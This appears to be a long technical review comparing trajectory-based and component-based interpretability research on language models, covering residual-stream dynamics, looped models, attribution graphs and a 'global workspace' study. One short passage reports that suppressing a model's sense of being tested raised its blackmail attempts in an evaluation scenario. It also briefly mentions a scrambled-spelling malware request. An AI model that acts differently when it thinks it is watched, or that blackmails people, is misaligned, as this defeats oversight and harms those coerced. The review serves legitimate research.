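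Real updates vary in size from layer to layer, so 11 may be close to 10.74 partly by coincidence. Still, a signal with no structure would produce about as much rotation as Fernando and Guitchounts observed. A fairer control would shuffle the updates instead of the states and add them up again, which would keep the path continuous.

Their follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), uses a better comparison, an untrained model with the same architecture. It treats each layer as one step and calculates that step's Jacobian. In all three models and at every layer, about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian came in complex pairs, which Jaca and colleagues interpret as rotation. But complex eigenvalues are normal for large matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex. The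 changes that training makes to the Jacobians are more informative than the rotation itself. Jaca and colleagues summarise the main change as a shift from rotation in early layers to nearly symmetric Jacobians, which stretch or shrink without turning, in late layers.

### Does the path correct itself?

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether a displaced state returns to its path. They used principal component analysis to reduce the states to two dimensions and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over this plane. They converted each point back into a state of 4,096 numbers and substituted it for the model's real state at a chosen layer. For comparison, they recorded the undisturbed path for a single prompt, a line of dialogue from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

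The state tended to move back towards the undisturbed path after substitutions at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after those at layer 0. The effect was even more drastic at layer 31. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the dynamics as attractor-like in the lower layers, although in these results that description fits the middle layers better.

They inferred the direction of return from the 12 sublayers after each substitution. Only strong contraction can be detected over so few steps, since a displacement that shrinks by 5% per sublayer would still have 54% of its original size after 12. Even strong contraction would not show that the layers were leading the state to an attractor, because later layers have different weights and may increase the displacement again.

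The two-dimensional plane is a bigger problem. Each substituted state has average values in the other 4,094 directions, so it has lost most of what the model had computed about the prompt at that position. Returning to the same part of the plane does not restore this information. With only one prompt, it is also impossible to tell whether states return to that prompt's path or drift towards a path that all prompts share. One could test this by taking two prompts whose paths differ, moving the state from one path to the other, and checking which next token the model predicts. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest swapping activations between inputs, and warn that teleporting a state may not reveal how the model responds to subtler changes.

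Jaca and colleagues measured much smaller displacements in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Attention and the MLP tended to enlarge them, while normalisation, which rescales the vector before each of these steps, counteracted the growth. The measurements show no sign of self-correction in the middle layers, but they don't refute the earlier result, because the models and the sizes of displacement differ.

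A stronger test would be to predict where a disturbed state goes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* poses this as an open problem: can a linear rule fitted to residual-stream paths predict the effect of an intervention several layers later?

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The shape of the vertical path may carry useful information even if the path has no attractor. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a possible answer, and examined whether the path differed between correct and incorrect answers.

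They began with simple measures of motion, such as the size of each layer's update (its "velocity"), how this size changes, how sharply the path bends and how long it is. In Llama 3.1 8B, velocity worked best, and on some benchmarks choosing answers by velocity was more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. But no measure did so well consistently, and in Qwen2.5-14B none came close to the model's own accuracy except on ARC-Easy.

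Damirchi and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, to classify answers from the full sequence of update vectors, taken layer by layer for every token. They compared it with a linear probe, which classifies answers from the state at one middle layer. They trained each classifier on one benchmark and tested it on eight others. For Llama, the average accuracies on those eight were as follows.

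| Training benchmark | Linear probe | Updates without order | Updates in order | States in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 73.2% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 72.8% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 69.9% |

The order of the updates accounted for about four to six points, which is some evidence that the path matters and not just the set of changes along it. The case for using updates instead of states is weaker, since states did better in two of the three rows. The two inputs also share much of their information, because a token's updates through layer ℓ sum to its state at that layer minus its initial vector. An LSTM given the updates could therefore in principle recover nearly everything they are meant to leave out.

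The averages are in doubt because of one result on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the lead over the linear probe in the first row falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) retested the method on a partly different set of benchmarks, counting a question as correct only if the right answer scored higher than every alternative. After training on ARC-Challenge, the updates scored 63.2% on unseen benchmarks and the linear probe scored 64.1%. With five other training benchmarks, the updates were ahead by 3 to 13 points. The updates therefore usually transfer better than a single state, but the advantage depends on the training data.

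The study's main argument is that an update's effect depends on the state's location as well as its motion. For example, if a decision boundary lies at zero, an update of +1 changes the decision when the state starts at −0.5 but not when it starts at 2. The study therefore added two kinds of information about location to the motion. The first is which of 128 learned regions the answer's final state falls in. The second is the direction, but not the length, of the state vector at six layers in the middle and later part of the network.

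This raised accuracy on unseen benchmarks by 7 to 12 points over motion alone. Making the motion classifier four times wider did not close the gap, so even if an LSTM could work out the location by adding up updates, it did not do this accurately enough. Each of the three sources of information, used alone, gave right answers to some questions where the other two gave wrong ones, which suggests that motion and location are both useful.

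These classifiers detect correctness, but they don't show how the model reached an answer. An answer could score high whether the model recalled it or worked it out, and two different mistakes could both score low. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features their LSTM learned remain implicit, and suggest intervening on parts of the model and using the LSTM's score to find which ones matter. On three of four tests of factual errors, the model's own probabilities identified the right answer more often than the combined classifier did.

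### Zigzags from token to token

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared the horizontal paths of over 25,000 chains of reasoning in law, science, code and mathematics, generated by instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. He recorded the final layer's state at each generated token and measured "coherence", the average cosine of the angle between consecutive steps. Coherence is 1 for a straight path and −1 for a path that reverses at every step.

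Coherence was between −0.40 and −0.42 for both models in all four domains. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and attributes it to the architecture, suggesting that attention and the feedforward layers pull the state in opposing directions.

He takes zero, the value for a random walk, as the baseline. But successive final-layer states need not form a random walk, since each is mainly used to predict a different next word. If the states were independent points h₁, h₂, h₃ scattered around a centre with variance σ², the steps h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂ would share h₂ with opposite signs. Their average product would be −σ², and each would have an average squared length of 2σ². In a space with many dimensions, coherence would then be close to −½. If neighbouring states instead had a correlation of 0.2 that faded geometrically with distance, coherence would be −0.4. The universal value is therefore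 close to the value for nearly independent states.

The proposed cause doesn't fit the measurement either, because attention and the MLP alternate within each layer, while Anderson's steps run from one token to the next at a single layer. He would need to measure the attention and MLP updates separately to show that they oppose each other. Shuffling the tokens would be informative here, unlike in the rotation test. Shuffled tokens should give about −0.5, and the difference from −0.4 would show how much the order of the text contributes.

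Anderson also reports differences between domains. In law, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, which he describes as the "crystallization" of legal reasoning. But he calculated this from the states at the end of the prompts, before the models had generated any reasoning. For code, the number was only 92 to 115, but there were 164 code problems, and 164 points span at most 163 dimensions.

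His most practical result is that the beginning of a path can help predict its end. In a pilot study on legal classification with the 8B model, a network predicted the final state from the state at the end of the prompt and the first step after it. A decoder using this prediction gave the right answer for 63.6% of new cases, about 10 percentage points above the baselines. This may mean that the model's answer was partly determined before it wrote out any reasoning, but the result does not show what the steps in between contributed.

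### Is text generation chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues treated generation as an iterated map and tested whether it is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small difference d₀ between two starting states grows on average as d₀e^{λt}, where the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive, but both paths stay within a limited region. The researchers added tiny random changes to the vectors of a prompt, then ran the DeepSeek model on each version, always choosing the highest-scoring token.

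In about 90% of pairs, both versions produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged. Exponential curves usually fitted the distances badly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens before the first difference. They used this count much like the time over which a chaotic system remains predictable.

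Such a jump can occur without exponential growth. If the two best candidates for the next token have scores of 5.00 and 4.99, a change of 0.02 in their difference can reverse the choice. From then on, the two versions process different texts, so a single step has introduced a large difference. How soon they diverge therefore depends partly on how soon the model reaches a near tie. The experiment shows that generation is sensitive to small changes, but the evidence for chaos in the strict sense is weak. Jaca and colleagues conclude more cautiously that their results support the possibility of chaos.

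They also intervened on the model by restricting attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1, the versions never diverged, since no token could affect another. With a very small window, the versions diverged almost at once. With an intermediate window, they didn't diverge, because they first generated enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of the window. With a large window, they diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the difference forward, and it identifies a part of the model that plays a particular role in the behaviour of the whole.

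The experiments also show why one token's vector is not the state of the system. Distances between single hidden states were noisy and often did not reflect differences in meaning, so Jaca and colleagues compared windows of 16 tokens or whole sentences. A plot of single vectors, such as the plots Anderson analysed, gives only a partial view of the trajectory.

### A looped model in detail

A systemic description has its best chance in looped models, because they apply one function repeatedly under a constant input. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four:

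- Ouro 1.4B and Huginn-0125, whose developers trained them from scratch with loops
- a version of Llama to which researchers added loops after its original training
- Parcae, which has 770 million parameters and also learned with loops from the start.

Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 loops on 256 mathematical word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the last loop. In Huginn, Parcae and the modified Llama, this distance fell rapidly and then stayed small. In Ouro, the state kept drifting. A few tokens in Huginn can show other behaviour, such as orbits, but they found that the vast majority reached a fixed point.

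The fixed point is also a cycle. Suppose a loop consists of three layers, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and the state X returns to itself after all three, so that

X = B₃(B₂(B₁(X))).

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying B₁ to both sides of X = B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) gives Y = B₁(B₃(B₂(Y))), so Y also returns to itself after a full loop. The state after each layer has its own fixed point under the full loop, and the network passes through these points in turn. Recording the state once per loop shows a point attractor, while recording it after every layer shows a cycle.

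The three models that settle have something in common that Ouro lacks. They feed a representation of the prompt back into the block at every loop, which researchers call input injection. A simplified form of the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Be + R,

where e represents the prompt and R stands for the nonlinear part. If x is a single number, A = 0.5, B = 1 and R = 0, the state settles at 2e. Each prompt then has its own fixed point, just as each constant input does in an ordinary recurrent network. Without injection, the prompt determines only the starting state. If every starting state led to the same fixed point, the model would forget the question, so it would need many attractors or a continuous one to remember it.

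Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer networks with random weights to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. With input injection, the state settled under most normalisation methods, but not Ouro's, and without injection it never settled. In trained models derived from Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2, the spectral radius of A (the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue) was between 0.45 and 0.52. When the spectral radius is below 1, the linear part of the update shrinks old differences, although the nonlinear part could still make the state unstable.

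Their most informative experiment varied stability directly. In a Parcae model with 140 million parameters, they replaced A with a single number ρ and trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1, using an average of 8 loops and at most 16. When they ran the ρ = 1 model for more loops than in training, its state kept growing and its predictions got worse, while the ρ = 0.25 model stayed stable. The versions were otherwise designed and trained almost identically, so this is strong evidence that a property of the whole trajectory affects what a model can do. Here, a systemic description predicts whether extra loops will make the model's predictions worse, without identifying what any part contributes.

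The same models also have parts with distinct roles. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, how well a linear probe could extract the answer and how close the state was to a final prediction. As the loops continued, individual layers settled into constant patterns of attention. In Ouro, Parcae and the modified Llama, the sequence of patterns within one loop resembled the sequence across all the layers of a comparable ordinary transformer. Huginn had a different sequence. When Ouro ran for more loops than it had used in training, its layers began to drift out of their roles.

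The fixed point alone does not show how the model gets there. In Huginn, the linear probe's accuracy rose sharply for about 10 loops and then levelled off, so the useful changes happened before the state reached the fixed point. Once a state stops changing, further loops add nothing. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling at a fixed point helps reasoning or restricts it.

Parts of the state may also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts the vectors of all tokens and the information that attention stores for later use as part of the full state. It found that tokens in Huginn converged after different numbers of loops, and that these numbers were only weakly related to the tokens' positions in the text (a rank correlation of 0.14). Later tokens could come close to their fixed points before earlier ones.

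### The same answer by different routes

Identical architectures can also have different dynamics. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) increased a parameter in looped networks that differed in their initial weights. In some, a fixed point met another and vanished, like the lower attractor of the self-exciting unit. In others, a complex pair of eigenvalues grew past 1 in magnitude, and the state began to circle. The amount of rotation in the Jacobian at rest did not reliably predict which type of bifurcation would occur, because the two groups overlapped. On a scale where 0 means no rotation, it ranged from 0.067 to 0.140 in the first group and from 0.098 to 0.190 in the second.

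*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit could carry out part of the reasoning, or could be a slowly fading disturbance that delays settling. Damping the orbit and checking whether accuracy falls would help distinguish these possibilities.

Models that apply the same map repeatedly and reach the same endpoint can still use different algorithms. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), small models had to follow arrows between the nodes of a graph for eight steps and report the final node. One model looped a two-layer block eight times and another looped it six times, and both were trained only on the final answer. Following one arrow per loop would take eight loops, so the six-loop model could not finish that way. The researchers converted the state after each loop into the node the model would give as its answer, and found that the models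 could reach the same target through different series of nodes. These differences were visible because each node has a meaning in the task. Measuring speed, curvature or distance from the final state would not have shown which node a model had reached.

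## Language models studied by parts, and tests that compare the two approaches

In the graph-following task, researchers knew in advance what each node meant. They have no such knowledge of a language model trained on ordinary text, so to describe it by parts, they must first find the parts. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept across many neurons. Some methods therefore split the model's activity into features, and others split its weights into components.

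### Features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a language model's state h as a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ….

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and aᵢ is its activity. There are usually many more features than dimensions. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − Σaᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣ|aᵢ|,

where the second term keeps most features at zero for any one input. Many features match concepts that people recognise. They show what a state contains, but not how the model computed it.

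In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to follow the computation. Their cross-layer transcoder predicts the model's MLP outputs instead of reconstructing its state. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error in those outputs plus a sparsity penalty. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with roughly a hundred active at each token.

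When this transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature is a plain sum. For example, an earlier feature with activity 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to that sum. An attribution graph shows these contributions. For the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph contains features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each promotes its word's initial, and together they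 promote "DAG".

The error nodes guarantee the exact match, so it doesn't show how much the features explain. A better measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. For the largest transcoder this share was 0.61, so about 39% came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A score that gives partial credit was 0.80. Researchers prune graphs to make them readable, which reduces how much the graphs explain. On one acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the partial-credit score from 0.87 to 0.70.

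Freezing attention also means that the graph does not show why the model attends to a particular word. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

A model and its graph can also produce the same output by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by removing features from the real model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also applied the same perturbations to the real model and to the version that the graph describes. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

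### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into components. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed this into a method and applied it to an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

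Some componential descriptions express each weight matrix as a sum of components of the form uvᵀ. Each component measures how far the state x points along v and outputs that multiple of u. In the notation of *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), it contributes g(v · x)u, where the gate g is above zero only if the component matters for the current token.

A separate network learns to predict this importance, g, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a number between g and 1 and checks whether the output changes. A component with g = 1 always stays, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. The objective has five terms:

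- the error when the multipliers are random
- the error when an optimiser picks the most damaging multipliers it can find
- the total importance of the components
- a penalty on components that matter for many tokens
- the size of whatever part of the weights the components leave out.

Varying the multipliers separately guards against a method that appears to succeed but misses components whose effects cancel. If one component adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removed them together could lead researchers to classify both as unimportant. Removing one at a time shows that the model relies on their balance.

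Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, which rose to 2.72 when all the components were present and only the unexplained remainder was missing. With only the components whose importance was above zero, the loss was 2.94. The original model had already reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the components kept at each token leave out much of what the model learned later.

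The optimiser's attacks exposed a more serious weakness. The divergence between the two models' predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers to 40.2 after 320 steps. A divergence that large means the output had collapsed, even though the attack changed only supposedly unimportant components. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an optimiser can always combine small amounts of noise from circuits that play almost no role.

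Removing some components did cause selective failures. In one example, the text contains an opening angled bracket followed by u and v, and the model gives the closing angled bracket a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the graph's attention output components in layer 2, this probability fell to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still gave some probability to a closing bracket but no longer favored the correct type, so those components carry information about the type of bracket more than about the need to close it.

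The number of parts the explanation needs depends on the test. A graph of 14 components predicts the bracket correctly if everything else is removed in the expected way, but it fails completely under attack. For the related prediction just after u, a graph that also had to withstand attacks needed 162 components.

### Whether the parts have dynamics

In an ordinary transformer, these features and components are static. A feature's activity depends only on the state it reads at that moment, and a weight component reads an input, passes or blocks it, and writes an output. Unlike a ring attractor, neither holds a state of its own.

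They can acquire dynamics if the model uses them repeatedly. Suppose a looped model adds the output of one component to its state at every loop, so that x becomes x + u(v · x). The quantity that the component reads, z = v · x, then becomes

(1 + v · u)z.

At each loop, z halves if v · u is −0.5, stays the same if it is 0, and grows by 10% if it is 0.1. The same kind of component can therefore act as a leak, a memory or an amplifier, depending on whether its output returns to the place it reads from.

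Something similar may happen across the layers of an ordinary transformer. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and then features for the two places reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but if the chain exists in the real model, it also removed the only dynamics in the explanation.

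### A shared workspace

A search for parts can also lead to a claim about how the whole model is organised. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory, which holds that a brain has many specialised processors and a shared space of limited capacity that they can all read from.

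Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the state affects the final state at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this Jacobian over 1,000 prompts and combined it with the matrix that turns final states into token scores. Moving the state along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

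In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the state's coordinates for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

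To test whether other directions would work just as well, the researchers also derived a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 10–15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

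The J-space also mattered for some tasks and not for others. After the model had read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed its answers about the passage's language and a famous author who wrote in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

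A workspace should also make its contents available to many processes. The same swap of France for China changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or in 101 at double strength. Gurnee and colleagues found from the weights that MLPs amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads copied these directions between tokens. Silencing those heads cut the rate at which the model detected an artificially inserted concept from 0.54 to 0.09, but changed its next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

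Two of their results concern dynamics more directly. They mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This looks like a boundary between basins, although the layers differ from one another, so there are no basins in the strict sense. A few features with sharp thresholds could produce the same curve. Pushing the state slightly after the switch and checking whether later layers restore it could distinguish these explanations.

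In the other experiment, the model read lists of words. Words from one category stayed in the J-space until a new category began, then disappeared within a few words. The new category, rather than the passage of time, cleared them. A systemic account would try to predict such replacements from a few variables, but Gurnee and colleagues did not attempt this.

Gurnee and colleagues' evidence for a privileged set of directions is strong, but their case for a workspace has several weaknesses. The lens picks out directions that affect the model's output, so their control over verbal reports is unsurprising. It covers only concepts with single-token names, and swaps worked worst for number words. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, but that noise may come from the lens rather than the model. They also suggest that "automatic" processing could be defined as whatever does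 not need the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition.

They found something like the theory's shared space, but they also acknowledge that they have no evidence of the separate, specialised processors that are supposed to share it, and that the broadcasting happens in one pass through the layers rather than through recurrent loops. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, commented on the study at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary was not an independent replication, since they say they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

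### What each description requires

Studies of parts and studies of trajectories often measure different things in different models, so their results seldom conflict. The table lists the evidence each description would need.

| | Componential description | Systemic description |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The activity and effects of candidate parts in several tasks | The path of the whole state, and a few variables that summarise it |
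| Intervention that tests it | Remove, swap or edit one part, then several together | Push the state, change an input gradually, or run the model for longer |
| What would support it | Removal harms some abilities and spares others, the same parts recur across tasks, and they recombine predictably | The variables predict whether the state recovers, when behaviour switches and where it ends up |
| What would refute it | Every removal harms everything, or known parts do not predict new combinations | States with the same values of the variables go on to behave differently |
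| Use for prediction | Which tasks a fault will affect, and which new tasks will be easy to learn | How much noise the model tolerates, and when extra steps stop helping |
| Use for changing behaviour | Edit one ability without affecting the others | Make a state more or less stable, or move the model to another state |

A failed removal refutes only the researcher's choice of parts. The real parts may be subspaces, as in the tanh networks of Driscoll and colleagues. The systemic test has a similar weakness, because a researcher can always add variables until states with the same values of those variables behave alike. A description with as many variables as the model has dimensions is accurate but no longer useful.

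Componential descriptions can now guide edits to a model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction so that the model would produce surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose a behaviour that seemed to have its own components.

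In a test scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues removed lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

### A model that remembers and negates

Suppose a model receives a number a between −1 and 1, stores it during a delay, and then receives a cue to output either a or −a. This resembles the MemoryPro and MemoryAnti tasks, except that the cue specifying which answer to give comes only after the delay.

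On a componential account, the model might have a memory m and a sign s and output s × m. The report cue sets s to 1, and the negate cue sets it to −1.

In a systemic description, the state might be a point in a plane that starts at (a, 0), with its horizontal coordinate as the output. The report cue leaves the point in place, and the negate cue rotates it 180 degrees about the origin to (−a, 0). A single variable would not be enough in continuous time, because negation reverses the order of values such as 0.2 and 0.5, and states moving along a line cannot pass one another.

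The two accounts make different predictions when the negate cue is unusually short or long. If the state rotates at a steady speed, a cue of half the usual length should give an output of 0, and one of twice the usual length should bring the state back to a. If a sign switches instead, it would stay at −1 after switching, however long the cue lasted.

Evidence of rotation would not rule out parts, because the connections that rotate the state might form a separate component. Researchers would also have to remove and recombine candidate parts. In the second row of the next table, weakening only the memory reduces a report to 0.5a, and weakening only the negator changes a negated answer from −a to −0.2a.

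| Test | Favours parts | Favours the whole | Favours a mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the candidate negator | The model answers a to both cues | Both answers fail, whichever candidate one removes | Negation fails and reports shift slightly |
| Weaken memory and negator together | The negated answer is −0.1a | The separate effects do not predict the answer, but the position in the plane does | The answer is close to −0.1a, with a correction that depends on a |
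| Add a task that compares a with a later number | The same memory works unchanged | The model needs a new landscape for the new task | The memory works, but its stored values move with the new cue |
| Push the state during the delay | The error appears in both answers, and the negator still reverses the stored value | Two variables predict the answer after any push, but no part accounts for it | Each part works normally after small pushes but not after large ones |

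The mixed outcomes correspond to the coupled pair of equations at a coupling of 0.2, where both memories survived but each changed how secure the other was. If most of the answer could be predicted from the separate parts and the rest from one measurable interaction, there would be no point in arguing over which description was right.

An ordinary language model need not carry the number forward if it appears early in the text, because attention can go back and read it when the cue arrives. After a push, the latest token's state might therefore seem to correct itself, as if an attractor had pulled it back, when the model had only read the number again. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to change the stored vectors of the number's own token.

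One could use the lens to test the parts by replacing a stored "seven" with "four" and checking whether the model then gives four when cued to report and minus four when cued to negate. Success with both cues would suggest that the two operations read the same memory. Failure would be hard to interpret because the lens did worst on number words.

### Fragments and summaries

Fernando and Guitchounts argue that existing methods have given only "fragmentary insights" into how language models work. They compare the search for circuits to the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. They also point out that even a few interacting elements can behave in ways that are hard to predict from the elements themselves.

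The circuit studies partly support this. Each attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, and the method fails completely on some prompts. When a user requested malware using scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. Bushnaq and colleagues say their graphs, too, show how strongly one component influences another but not the function that connects them, so one cannot calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

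A set of local explanations may not amount to a general one. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every input, where each component only produces the right output for its own input. This decomposition would reproduce the model's behaviour on all the training data using one component at a time, but it would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about the model.

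Their robustness requirement is meant to exclude such cases. If the components in set S₁ explain the output on one input and those in S₂ explain the output on another, the model should still give both outputs when S₁ and S₂ are switched on together. One could then combine explanations of single prompts into accounts of whole behaviours. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, so their answer to the objection still depends on further research, for which the requirement provides a clear test.

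Fernando and Guitchounts infer from strong correlations and low-dimensional paths that the computation may be spread widely across the network. Circuit researchers can reply that a summary of the trajectory does not identify a mechanism. A low-dimensional path could come from either a local or a distributed mechanism.

A network of 1,000 units that all excite one another and themselves with weights of 0.002 can behave like the self-exciting unit from the first section, which has a feedback weight of 2. If the 1,000 units start with equal activity, each obeys the single unit's equation, so the network's average activity follows the same path to the same attractors. Recording that average without disturbing the network would not reveal how differently the two systems respond to damage. Silencing the single unit destroys its memory at once, while silencing one of the 1,000 units lowers the total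 feedback only to 1.998 and changes almost nothing. The large network loses its memory only when half its units are silenced and the feedback has fallen to 1.

This reply is more convincing against measures such as speed, curvature and a path in two dimensions than against a systemic account that predicts the results of interventions. For example, the stability of Blayney and colleagues' looped models predicted the effect of extra loops.

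Researchers could also compare the two approaches directly by perturbing the same model in the same ways and checking each approach's predictions. Both an attribution graph and a rule fitted to the paths of the whole state predict how a perturbation will affect later layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs' predictions were fairly good after one layer and got worse after that. If a rule with a few variables predicted the effects better several layers later, it would capture something about the model that the list of parts had missed.
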